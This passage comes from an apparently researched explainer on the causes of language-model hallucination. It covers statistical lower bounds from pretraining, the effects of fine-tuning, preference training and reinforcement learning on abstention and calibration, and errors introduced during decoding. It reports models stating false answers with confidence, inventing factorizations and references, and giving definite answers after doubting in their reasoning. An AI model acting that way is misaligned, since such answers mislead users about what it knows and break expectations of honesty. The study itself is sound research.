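Pretraining lowers the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p̂ over the training text. Suppose that 40% of that text lies above the cut-off but only 30% of the model's output does, so that δ is 0.1. Multiplying every probability above the cut-off by a factor s slightly greater than 1, then rescaling so that the total is still 1, would lower the loss. Kalai and colleagues calculate that the slope of the loss at s = 1 is exactly δ in size. As long as δ is not zero, training can still lower the loss with a simple adjustment of this kind, and a large network should be flexible enough to make it. The model that always abstains has an infinite loss, because it gives the dates in the text a probability of zero.

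A small δ is a weak form of calibration because it concerns only one cut-off. The know-nothing model above meets it perfectly. This property also differs from the calibration of a model's confidence in its answers. A model that states a date only when sure, and otherwise abstains, can have very accurate confidence but a large δ, because its output no longer resembles the training text.

Direct evidence that real base models have a small δ is limited. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 show good calibration on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning. But *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) notes that its theory concerns generating whole statements, not choosing among four options.

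### Facts without a pattern

Theorem 1 leaves open which statements are hard for a model to check. Spelling follows patterns, so a model trained on enough text can reject "Greatings" without having seen that particular mistake. Theorem 3 covers the extreme case of facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, which Kalai and colleagues call arbitrary facts. Each question c has one right answer, drawn at random from a set of possible answers and independently of every other question. The training text sometimes contains the answer and sometimes an abstention.

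If the training text never gives a certain person's birthday, nothing else in it bears on the date, so the date might as well be drawn at random after training. In their supplementary proof, Kalai and colleagues use this to show that the checker's expected error on such questions is exactly one half, whatever probabilities the model assigns. Because the generative error rate is at least roughly twice the checker's error rate, its lower limit is roughly the probability that a new example from the same source would state an answer that the training text never gave. Statisticians call this the missing mass.

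In 1953, I. J. Good published a method, devised by Alan Turing, for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose a text contains 1,000 birthday statements, and 200 of them concern people whose birthday it gives only once. If we set one statement aside at random, there is a 20% chance that the other 999 never give that person's birthday. A new statement from the same source is in nearly the same position, so about 20% of new statements should concern birthdays that the text has missed. This share is called the missing mass, and the Good-Turing method estimates it as the share of examples that occur exactly once.

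The singleton rate, sr, applies this to questions and answers. It is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, N. By Theorem 3, whatever the training algorithm, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The denominator min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers for any question. The numerator, 2, counts the valid responses, which are the right answer and an abstention. The third term accounts for chance variation in the sample and shrinks as N grows.

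The supplement also contains a model that comes close to this limit. It memorizes every answer in the training data. For any other question, it abstains as often as the training distribution does and otherwise picks an answer at random. Its δ is zero, and its error rate is at most sr − sr/(max|E_c| + 1) + 13/√N, again with 99% probability. The model's behavior also explains why adding abstentions to the training text does not remove the problem. If half of the questions about obscure people in the text are answered "I don't know", the model abstains on half of those whose answers it has not memorized and invents a date for the rest.

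### A worked example with birthdays

Let the singleton rate be 0.2. Each person has 364 wrong dates, ignoring leap years, so the second term is 2/364, or 0.0055. With 100 million training examples, √N is 10,000 and ln N is 18.4, which makes the third term (35 + 110.5)/10,000, or 0.0146. If δ is zero, the lower limit is 0.2 − 0.0055 − 0.0146, or about 18%. The sampling term matters much more in smaller datasets:

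| Training examples | Sampling term | Lower limit for any model with δ = 0 | Upper limit for the memorizing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.118 | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 10 billion | 0.002 | 19.3% | 20.0% |

With fewer than about 300,000 examples, the lower bound is negative, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Miscalibration is also subtracted in full, so a δ of 0.05 would lower the bound from 18% to 13%.

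Kalai and colleagues summarize the result as saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, models should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. That wording is a little loose, because the singleton rate in the theorem is a share of training examples, not of distinct facts. If 100 birthday statements include 40 about each of two celebrities and one about each of 20 other people, the singleton rate is 20%, even though 20 of the 22 people appear only once. The error rate is also an average that weights each question by how often it comes up in the training text, so it mostly reflects questions about the two celebrities. Someone who asks mainly about obscure people would see far more errors than the average.

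The memorizing model answers every singleton correctly, so the theorem does not mean that models get singletons wrong. The model's errors come from facts that the text never states, and the number of singletons only indicates how many of those facts there are.

The training text mentions country capitals often, so their singleton rate is close to zero and the lower limit on errors is uninformative. Models rarely get them wrong. The rate is high for obituaries and the minutes of town meetings, because most of what they contain is never repeated elsewhere. More text does not necessarily help. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many kinds of data a constant fraction of items appears exactly once, however large the collection grows, and that developers work to remove duplicates.

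Their 2023 paper had already proved a simpler version of Theorem 3, without prompts or abstentions. Their example of an arbitrary fact is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. If half of all posts about such facts occur only once, a calibrated model should invent about half of the ones it generates. They also note that the argument does not extend to faithfulness errors, which contradict a supplied document. A system can check a summary against its source and discard it if the two disagree, so there is no statistical reason these errors have to occur.

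### Patterns that a model represents badly

A model can also fail on facts that do follow a pattern, if its design can't capture the pattern. To include this case, Kalai and colleagues consider every checker that one could obtain from a given type of model by changing its parameters and its cut-off. They write opt(G) for the error rate of the best one. If even the best checker is poor, the generative error rate must be high:

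err ≥ 2 × opt(G) − max|V_c|/min|E_c| − δ

The paper's example is the trigram model, a design from the 1980s and 1990s that predicts each word from the two before it. Suppose it has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" equally often. The right endings are "her mind" and "his mind", but the model sees only "out of" in both cases, so it must give "her" the same probability each time. If that probability is 0.7, it errs on 30% of the sentences about a woman and 70% of those about a man, an average of 50%. Every other value gives the same average. No amount of training text would help, because "She" and "He" lie outside the two words the model can use. For questions with exactly one valid response and at least C options, Theorem 4 drops the calibration term and puts the minimum error rate at 2 × (1 − 1/C) × opt(G), where opt(G) is the best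 checker's error rate. With two options and a best checker that is wrong half the time, the minimum is also 50%.

Letter counting is a more recent example. In May 2025 the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". The correct answer is 1, but in ten attempts it answered 2 or 3, and other chatbots gave answers as high as 7. A tokenizer may split the word into D, EEP, SEE and K, so the model doesn't receive it letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, which is from the same company but writes out intermediate reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly. OpenAI's preprint assumes that the two models had similar training data and attributes their different results to the models themselves. That seems reasonable, although neither model's training data is public.

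Invented references to books and articles have been among the best-known hallucinations, although one would expect few of them from Theorem 3 alone. No rule determines who wrote what, but authors want people to find their work. A typical article appears on a personal web page, in a curriculum vitae, on a publication server and in other articles' reference lists, so the singleton rate should be low. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the errors arise because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Kalai and Vempala mention limited capacity as a possible cause, because even a network with more parameters than there are articles must use them to store much else. They see this as a reason to let a model consult a database when it answers, even one built entirely from its own training text.

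No experiment in either paper tests this explanation, but it fits the finding by Calderon and colleagues that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored nearly all of the Wikipedia facts they were tested on but often failed to recall them. A reference to work that never existed, like the trial by "Harlow and Pettifer", is harder to account for, because the model had nothing to store.

### False statements in the training text

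Real training text also contains conspiracy theories, common misconceptions and mistakes, and base models reproduce some of them. The preprint lists this as a separate cause, "garbage in, garbage out", but does not analyze it formally because the mechanism is obvious. Since the theorems assume error-free text, Kalai and colleagues expect real error rates to be higher than their lower bounds.

Repetition in the training text helps a model learn true facts, but it also reinforces popular myths. A myth that appears in thousands of documents adds nothing to the singleton rate, yet the model may state it with high confidence. Post-training has reduced some errors of this kind, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Outdated statements, like the answer about the Tokyo Olympics in the previous section, are a related problem.

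### How well the assumptions hold

Several simplifications in Theorem 3 probably make its lower limit on errors too low. The theorem assumes that each fact can be stated in only one way, and that users ask the questions found in the training text, in the same proportions. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when either assumption fails.

The assumption that facts are random does not fully hold, because many real facts can be partly predicted from others. A person's name may suggest their nationality, and a chemist can often say which untested compounds are likely to be stable. Kalai and Vempala's basic version of the assumption treats all unseen statements as equally likely to be true. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) observe that this leaves a model with practically no chance of discovering anything,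 since almost every new statement it could make would be false.

They replace the assumption with a "frontier" of promising candidates, each with a probability between α and β of being true, given the training data. Within the frontier, the expected ratio of discoveries to hallucinations lies between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). If every candidate has a 50% chance of being true, the model makes on average one false proposal for each discovery, and if every candidate has a 10% chance, it makes nine.

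To test this, Uzunoglu and colleagues fine-tuned two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b, to propose chemical formulas with specified properties. They varied the share of training examples whose combination of elements appeared only once (singletons) from 0% to 100%, then tested the models on materials added to a public database after the training snapshot. More singletons led to more discoveries in both models, and a second experiment on DNA sequences gave the same result. They also counted gpt-oss-20b's hallucinations on unseen materials from the original snapshot, and there discoveries and hallucinations rose together. The test accepts only the recorded formula, so some rejected proposals may be good materials. But the result casts doubt on whether developers should try to remove rare facts, at least in models meant for research.

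Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory on factual statements. They trained very simple models that predict each item from the previous one on 10,000 lists, each giving an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year. By changing how often facts repeated, they raised the share of singletons (facts that appear only once) from 0% to 100%, and the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. At 100% singletons, a perfectly calibrated model should err nearly all the time. The lower rate they observed is consistent with the theory because miscalibration rose along with the singletons, which lowers the theoretical minimum hallucination rate by the same amount. Miao and Kearns found that the exact relationship varied with the type of model and the data, so they use the formula to predict the direction of the effect, not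 its exact size.

They then changed the calibration while keeping the singleton rate fixed at 28%. They trained a small language model, T5-Small, on invented biographies, and for the last part of training they repeated 5% of the examples ten times each. The model became overconfident about those people, and its hallucination rate fell by about 40%, while its accuracy on direct questions barely changed. This agrees with the theory, in which greater miscalibration allows a lower hallucination rate.

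The results were less consistent for two versions of GPT-2, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots. Late repetition increased hallucinations, while early repetition reduced them by 8% to 10%. The theory does not predict this effect of timing. These models are also very small by current standards, and Miao and Kearns fine-tuned existing models instead of pretraining new ones, so their experiments are better evidence for the mechanism than for any particular figure for a modern model.

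### Is hallucination inevitable?

People have often taken results like these to mean that language models will always hallucinate. Kalai and Vempala warn against this reading in the introduction to their paper, despite its title. Their result concerns calibrated models, and post-training can make a model less calibrated in their sense. (Whether it does so in a useful way depends partly on how benchmarks score abstention, as a later section explains.)

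Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether a model can avoid hallucination by giving up calibration. They kept the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and defined a model's innovation rate as the probability it gives to statements outside its training data. If there are at most K true statements and |U| unseen ones, then on average at least 1 − K/|U| of that probability falls on falsehoods. With 1,000 true statements and a million unseen ones, that is 99.9%. Neither spreading the probability widely nor concentrating it on one statement helps, because nearly all unseen statements are false and the model has no way to pick out the true ones. A miscalibrated model therefore avoids hallucination only if it never goes beyond its training data. Saying "I don't know" need not count as going beyond the data if the phrase appears there.

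*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) makes a stronger claim. It argues that no computable language model can be free of hallucination, whatever its design or training data. The proof uses Cantor's diagonalization method. It numbers all the models in a family, including every stage of their training, and all possible questions, starting from 0. It then defines the "truth" so that the right answer to question 0 differs from model 0's answer, the right answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong at least once. If the right answer to each question also differs from the answers of all earlier models on the list, every model is wrong infinitely often.

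Xu and colleagues' proof is valid, but it shows less than their paper's title suggests. They give each question exactly one correct output and count everything else as a hallucination, so "I don't know" is an error unless it is the designated answer. They concede in their discussion that a model that never answers never hallucinates. OpenAI's preprint offers a more useful counterexample. It describes a program that uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator to answer questions such as the chemical symbol for gold or the sum of 3 and 8, and replies "I don't know" to everything else.

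Xu and colleagues also prove only that, for any model, one can construct a set of right answers that the model gets wrong. These need not be the right answers in our world. Their argument is stronger for specific tasks that take too long to compute, such as listing every string of length n made from two letters. The list doubles in length each time n increases by one, so a model whose computing time grows more slowly will eventually fail. But a model could abstain on these tasks too. Xu and colleagues also accept that their main theorem does not apply to systems that can look up answers in an outside source.

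Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, point out that even infinitely many errors may matter little in practice, because an infinite set of questions can have a tiny total probability. For example, a model that fails on every question longer than a million words fails on infinitely many, but hardly anyone would ever ask one. They prove that, with a suitable algorithm and enough good training data, the probability of a hallucination can be made as close to zero as desired. This result, too, is about what is possible in principle. The data required may far exceed what exists, and the missing facts in Theorem 3 are a case where the data fall short.

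Avoiding errors can make a model less useful. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) asks whether a system that learns from valid examples can produce the full range of valid output and nothing invalid. According to OpenAI's preprint, for broad families of languages, a model that goes beyond the examples it has seen must either produce some invalid output or leave out part of what is valid. The second failure is called mode collapse. Miao and Kearns describe a mild version of it as a risk of their own method, since a model that has seen some biographies ten times as often as others may keep returning to those people. The program with the database is the extreme case: it is never wrong, but it can't answer any question its makers did not foresee.

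## How post-training can teach a model to assert what it does not know

A pretrained model invents answers partly because invented answers resemble its training text. Post-training sometimes corrects this by teaching the model to say "I don't know", but the usual methods can also make it worse. Training on example answers, on human preferences and on problems with checkable answers can each reward assertions the model has no basis for.

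The evidence for this varies in strength. In a controlled experiment, researchers train copies of one model and change only one part of the training, so they can attribute any difference in the results to that change. Comparing a company's base model with its finished assistant is easier but gives weaker evidence, because the company changed many things between the two.

### Example answers that contain unfamiliar facts

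Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers written by people or by another model. Suppose one example answers "Where is Benedict located?" with "Hubbard County", a fact the base model never learned. Training makes the model more likely to answer "Hubbard County", where before it gave answers such as Louisiana and New Mexico. The person who wrote the example knew the answer or looked it up, but the model gets only the text, a confident answer to a question about an unfamiliar place. Many such examples might teach it to answer confidently whether or not it has learned the fact.

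Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this conjecture on PaLM 2-S, a Google model of that period. To find out what it already knew, they put each question to it in ten prompts, each with four solved examples. For every prompt they took one answer by greedy decoding and 16 by sampling, and then sorted the questions into four categories:

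| Category | Right answers from the base model | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Greedy answer right in all ten prompts | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Greedy answer right in some prompts | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Only sampled answers ever right | 17% |
| Unknown | Never | 36% |

The researchers built training sets of equal size with different shares of Unknown examples. They trained the model on each set for 50 passes, by which point it had memorized every example. They also recorded its peak accuracy, which usually came after 5 to 10 passes. The test questions did not overlap with the training questions, so the model had to answer them from what it had learned in pretraining.

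The model learned the Unknown examples much more slowly than the others. At the best point it had memorized few of them, and removing them from the training set made almost no difference. After 50 passes they did clear harm. A model trained only on Unknown examples scored 37.5% at its best point and 25.8% at the end, and its accuracy on HighlyKnown test questions fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. A linear formula fitted the results well:

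accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of the set that is known and memorized) − 8.3 × (share that is unknown and memorized)

Memorizing unknown facts also made the model less accurate on types of questions that were not in the training set. For instance, learning the locations of unfamiliar places could make it worse at naming an organization's founder. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned a general tendency to give answers without grounds.

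They also replaced the answers to the Unknown examples, which made up half the set, with "I don't know". At its best point, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, compared with 43.0% when it answered everything. As a share of all questions, right answers fell from 43% to about 36%, and wrong answers from 57% to about 22%. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) similarly reports that a model's wrong answers to unfamiliar questions tend to mirror the responses attached to unfamiliar training examples.

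This controlled experiment used only one model. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) repeated it on Qwen and Llama models and confirmed the effect. When a small Qwen model was trained on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, its accuracy on other well-known facts peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points. When the model was trained only on known facts, its accuracy ended at about 96%.

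Kaplan and colleagues, however, dispute that the harm comes from a habit of answering beyond one's knowledge. They taught the model invented facts about which country a place is in. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". If the habit were to blame, both kinds should do equal damage. But a million name-like places lowered accuracy on facts the model had known by 39 points, while a million codes lowered it by no more than 4. Replacing parts of the invented names with code reduced the damage step by step. The researchers conclude that the main cause is interference. "Bergadena" and "Milan" have similar representations inside the network, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes the answer for Milan towards Greece.

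That is strong evidence, but the experiment tested only facts the model already had. The habit explanation has better support when a model guesses about facts it never had. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) split crowd-written example answers into individual claims and counted a factual claim as known if a 4-billion-parameter Qwen base model could recall it consistently under differently worded questions. About 79% of the claims passed, so the model did not reliably know roughly a fifth of the facts in these ordinary examples.

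They then trained three versions on the same prompts, each with 1,777 answers and 302 abstentions, and varied the share of known claims in the answers. Afterwards they asked each version for biographies of 500 people:

| Known share of factual claims in training | Biographies declined | Claims supported by Wikipedia | Number of supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% | 3,680 |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% | 4,268 |
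| 100% | 214 | 51.8% | 2,679 |

All three versions were trained on the same number of abstentions, but only the last declined often, probably because abstentions in the other two training sets did not consistently match gaps in the model's knowledge. The cautious version also produced fewer true claims in total, and the training answers differed somewhat in how many claims they contained. The jump between 50% and 100% suggests that partial filtering may achieve little, though this is one small model and one dataset.

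The distribution of unfamiliar facts in the training data also matters. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented people with a birth year, death year, university and major for *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*. When every training example about one attribute was new to the model, accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half. Even a few unknown examples severely reduced accuracy if the training set had no known ones of the same type, but mixing in known ones delayed the decline. The model's attention to the person's name also weakened, meaning it gave those tokens less weight when producing the answer. A small amount of familiar material late in training restored much of that attention.

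Developers can limit this effect by stopping training early or filtering the examples. Gekhman and colleagues note that Meta aligned the example answers for its Llama 3 models with what the models had learned in pretraining. Kaplan and colleagues penalized the model for drifting from its earlier output probabilities, which cut the loss from about 15 points to 2 while the model still learned the new facts.

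### Preferences for answers without doubt

The next stage uses raters' choices between two replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate network called a reward model learns to predict those choices, and the language model is then trained to produce replies that score highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs, to make the preferred reply more probable relative to the rejected one. Neither method checks whether the model is well calibrated. A rater who can't verify the replies may choose the one that sounds surer, and training then reinforces the confident tone.

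*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured this preference in a reward model. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, statements with added phrases of certainty 0.82, and statements with phrases of doubt −1.86. The human raters' choices likewise showed a bias against doubt but no preference for extra certainty. Training on these preferences would therefore encourage plain, unqualified statements. All the newer reward models tested in *One Bias After Another* (2026) significantly preferred a wrong answer stated directly to a wrong answer stated with uncertainty. Their accuracy in picking the right answer dropped by an average of 22.6% when that answer expressed uncertainty. These tests isolate the effect of wording on the score, but they don't measure how much training on that score changes a model.

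To study this, researchers have mostly looked at calibration. The early evidence came from GPT-4, whose calibration got worse in post-training, as the previous section noted, while its accuracy hardly changed. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the base model averaged 73.7% on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams, and the post-trained model averaged 74.0%. The model's probabilities had become a less reliable guide to what it knew, but there was no sign that it knew less.

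Some of this damage is reversible. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that a model trained with RLHF looked very miscalibrated, but that a decoding temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on several tasks. With two options, that temperature lowers a confidence of 90% to about 71%. Since the same temperature worked on several tasks, training probably exaggerated the model's confidence but left it informative about which answers were right. The paper warns that heavier reinforcement learning might cause miscalibration that temperature can't correct.

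Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measured calibration on free-form answers in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They sampled many answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters were well calibrated when they answered directly, but their post-trained versions were not reliably so. The paper explains this much as the previous section argued for a small δ: pretraining tends to remove overconfidence that a simple adjustment could correct. Rewarding preferred replies does not correct it. Base models also lost calibration when they reasoned step by step before answering, so post-training is not the only cause of poor calibration.

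In *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), Huang, Li and colleagues compared five open base models with their post-trained versions on about 22,000 trivia questions. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of the token probabilities in each reply. Each base model gave 38 to 104 wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.95, while each post-trained version gave 560 to 2,061, or 10 to 35 times as many. The post-trained versions' accuracy was also 8 to 11 percentage points lower.

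The measure may inflate the increase, because post-trained models tend to reply in full sentences. If one token in a ten-token sentence has a probability of 60% and the other nine are near 100%, the geometric mean is 0.95. But this doesn't seem to explain the whole increase. When Huang and colleagues removed the chat formatting and used the base models' prompt format, the three models they tested this way still made 4 to 14 times as many near-certain errors as their base versions. When they sampled ten new answers to the questions behind such errors, the model repeated the false answer in 68% of cases. The chat format also contributes. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), an overview, cites evidence that post-trained models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from the user.

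These comparisons are between finished models, so they can't isolate the effect of preference training. Huang and colleagues come closer with an experiment on DPO, whose loss keeps falling as the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected replies widens. When they capped that gap while training Mistral-7B, errors of which the model was nearly certain fell by up to 35% compared with standard DPO.

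*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained a small Qwen model on the same data using different methods. The model's confidence was well calibrated after training on example answers, and worse calibrated after reinforcement learning or DPO. The experiment may exaggerate the harm from DPO because, for trivia questions and arithmetic problems, the rejected reply in each pair was an empty string. These pairs taught the model to prefer answering to silence, but never showed it a wrong answer to avoid. In contrast, *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found that training on example answers significantly damaged calibration and that RLHF added little further damage. Its examples included synthetic data, which it found especially harmful, so the quality of the examples may explain part of the disagreement.

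Users see a model's wording, not its token probabilities, and the wording is no better a guide to whether an answer is right. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested released models and found that they hedged 25% of their wrong answers and 11% of their right ones. Hedging therefore separated wrong answers from right ones only slightly better than chance (an AUROC of 0.56).

### Rewards for right answers only

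Reasoning models owe much of their skill to reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming. The model attempts a problem, a program compares the final answer with the known one, and the attempt earns 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Suppose that the model makes eight attempts, of which one is right, five are wrong and two end in "I don't know". A common version of the method compares each reward with the group's average, here 0.125. Training then makes the right attempt more likely and the other seven less likely, and it discourages each abstention exactly as much as each wrong answer. If all eight attempts fail, the rewards are equal and that problem teaches the model nothing. Abstaining therefore never gains anything, while a guess occasionally does. (A later section proves the general result.)

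In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) measured how this affects abstention. They used this reward to train four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition problems. Before and after training, they tested the models on three sets of unanswerable questions: word problems written by people, factual questions such as where all aliens are located, and competition problems with a piece of information removed or altered. The prompt told the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer.

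One altered problem asks which number someone erased from a list of consecutive integers, given the average of the rest. The problem no longer states where the list starts, so it has several solutions. A model trained in the standard way assumed that there were 18 integers and answered 37. But the list could also run from 18 to 52, in which case the erased number is 21.

After training, all four models declined to answer less often on all three test sets. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's rate on the unanswerable word problems fell from an already low 30% to 8%, and for most combinations of model and test set the rate ended at or near zero. Song and colleagues call this loss the hallucination tax. Because the experiment compares each model with itself before training, it is good evidence that this training reduces abstention, at least in small models.

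The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones on which only "I don't know" earned a point. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 85% of the unanswerable word problems, but its accuracy on answerable school-level problems fell from 90% to 85%. Some models' accuracy fell by up to 10 points on a harder competition. The smallest model barely improved until the share of unanswerable training problems reached 30%.

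The fix is narrower than these figures suggest. On answerable problems, "I don't know" still received the same reward as a wrong answer, so the models learned to spot defective questions but not to admit when a sound question was too hard for them. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also declined 99% of the unanswerable factual questions, but the test by Song and colleagues included no answerable ones, so a model that declined every factual question would have scored even higher.

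The same kind of reward can make a model's confidence misleading before it reasons but useful afterwards. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in three ways on the same mathematics problems. They first tested whether the model's confidence before reasoning was higher on problems it went on to solve. The original model had an AUROC of 0.59. After reinforcement learning this fell to 0.32, which is worse than chance, because the model tended to be more confident on the problems it would fail. Its confidence over completed reasoning, however, had become useful. Taking a majority vote among only the most confident tenth of its solutions raised accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8%, whereas the same filter lowered accuracy for the copies trained by the other two methods. A system that uses this model's confidence to decide whether to abstain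 would do badly if it decided before the model reasoned, but might do better if it waited.

Released reasoning models show a similar tendency to answer even when a question is ill-posed. *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites AbstentionBench and other work in which models gave definite answers to such questions, sometimes after expressing doubt in their reasoning.

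Neither preference training nor reinforcement learning has to suppress abstention, as OLMo 3 shows. Its developers released the 7-billion-parameter model after each stage of post-training, and Becker and colleagues gave every version their 500 biography prompts. The model declined 9 after training on example answers, 200 after preference training and 229 after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The share of its claims that Wikipedia supported rose from 31% to 46% and then 52%, and the total number of supported claims was slightly higher at the end than at the start. The stages differed in their data as well as their methods, so this comparison can't show what caused the change. Alibaba's finished version of the small Qwen model declined 243 of the same biographies, while the version that Becker and colleagues trained on the unfiltered example answers declined 4.

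## How errors arise while text is being generated

A trained model represents uncertainty only as probabilities. Decoding turns these probabilities into a single text, which usually doesn't show the uncertainty. More errors can enter as the text grows, because the model takes its own earlier words as input, along with anything a search tool adds.

### How decoding turns doubt into a claim

Suppose a user asks in which month Mia Holdner was born, and the reply so far reads "Mia Holdner was born in". Suppose also that the next token can only be one of four months or "a", which opens the phrase "a month I don't know". The table gives the chance that each decoding method picks each token. Plain sampling uses the model's own probabilities, which are invented for this example. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches p, and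 draws only from those. With p at 0.7, it keeps April, March and May, which add up to 75%.

| Next token | Plain sampling | Greedy | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 | Top-p 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 30% | 100% | 40% | 25% | 40% |
| March | 25% | 0% | 28% | 23% | 33% |
| May | 20% | 0% | 18% | 20% | 27% |
| August | 15% | 0% | 10% | 18% | 0% |
| a (month I don't know) | 10% | 0% | 4% | 14% | 0% |
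| *Replies that name a wrong month* | 66% | 67% | 69% | 64% | 71% |

The last row assumes that the model's probabilities are well calibrated. Among many people for whom the model computes these same figures, April would then be the right answer for a third, because it has 30 of the 90 points shared among the months.

All five methods usually state one month without qualification. "Mia Holdner was born in April" reads the same whether April had a probability of 30% or 99%. Greedy decoding removes the randomness but not the model's uncertainty. It names the right month more often than plain sampling does (33% against 24%), but it never abstains, so it gives about as many wrong answers as plain sampling. It also repeats the same wrong month every time, whereas repeated sampling would produce several different months and so reveal the uncertainty. Some of the methods in a later section make use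 of this.

Temperature seems to matter little in real models too. In *HALLUHARD*, a test of long answers with citations, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) measured a hallucination rate of 60.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 at temperature 0 and 59.6% at temperature 1. For GLM-4.7, the rates were 77.1% and 77.5%.

### How a wrong first word leads to more errors

The model had already written "Mia Holdner was born in" when it reached the uncertain token, and few ways of abstaining fit after those words. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) studied a stronger form of this effect in the chatbots of that time in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They asked GPT-4 whether 9677 is prime. It answered no and explained that 13 × 745 = 9677. The number is prime, and 13 × 745 is 9685. When they asked in a new session whether 13 is a factor of 9677, GPT-4 correctly said no.

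A chatbot asked about a large prime number may wrongly say that it isn't prime and then give a false factorization. One explanation is that the chatbot answers before it has done enough computation. GPT-4 and ChatGPT opened with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time when tested on yes-or-no questions. But a transformer, the type of neural network behind these chatbots, does a limited amount of computation for each token, and theoretical work suggests that this is too little to determine whether a large number is prime. The first word is therefore partly a guess. It then becomes part of the input for every later token, and since "No" is usually followed by reasons for "no" in ordinary text, a false factorization becomes a likely continuation. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) describes this as a strengthened association with the false answer, and adds that a false premise in the user's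 question can have the same effect.

To measure the effect, Zhang and colleagues wrote 1,500 yes-or-no questions. A third were about prime numbers, a third asked whether any US senator had both represented a given state and attended a given college, and a third asked whether a list of 12 flights connected two cities. ChatGPT answered about 40% correctly and GPT-4 about 17%. They then took the false claims from each model's explanations and asked the same model about them in a new session. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%, so most of these errors did not come from missing knowledge.

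Both sets of figures need some caution. Every question in a group had the same right answer ("Yes" for the primes, "No" for the other two), so the accuracy partly reflects which answer a model usually gives when it guesses. In the second stage the right response was always to reject the claim, which would inflate the score of a model that tends to say no.

Changing the decoding method did not help. Errors were about as common at temperatures of 0.6 and 0.9 as with greedy decoding. Top-p sampling discards improbable tokens, so it can only make an immediate "Yes" or "No" more likely. Beam search might do better, because it develops several partial texts at once and keeps those with the highest total probability, but the researchers could not test it because OpenAI's service did not offer it.

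Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question helped much more. Both models then solved all the senator questions, and their error rates fell to 10% or less on the primes and 30% or less on the flights. A false step could still cause errors in later steps. In one flight problem, ChatGPT wrote that there were three flights out of a city that had only two, then used the invented one. In about 95% of the cases where GPT-4 still failed, its reasoning contained a false claim that it could reject when asked about it separately.

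Today's reasoning models write out such steps without being asked, so they no longer have to commit to an answer in the first word. They can also go back and correct a step. Zhang and colleagues had proposed teaching models to do this with examples of wrong solutions followed by an apology and a right one. However, a model may not use this ability. As the previous section noted, reasoning models sometimes express doubt in their reasoning but still give a definite answer to an ill-posed question.

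### Errors in longer conversations: HalluHard

In a conversation, the model's earlier replies become part of its input. The HalluHard benchmark, which Fan and colleagues published in February 2026, measures errors over three turns. Its 950 opening questions cover law, research papers and medical guidelines (250 each) and programming (200). After each of the first two replies, a second language model reads the conversation and writes a follow-up question. Every question comes with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

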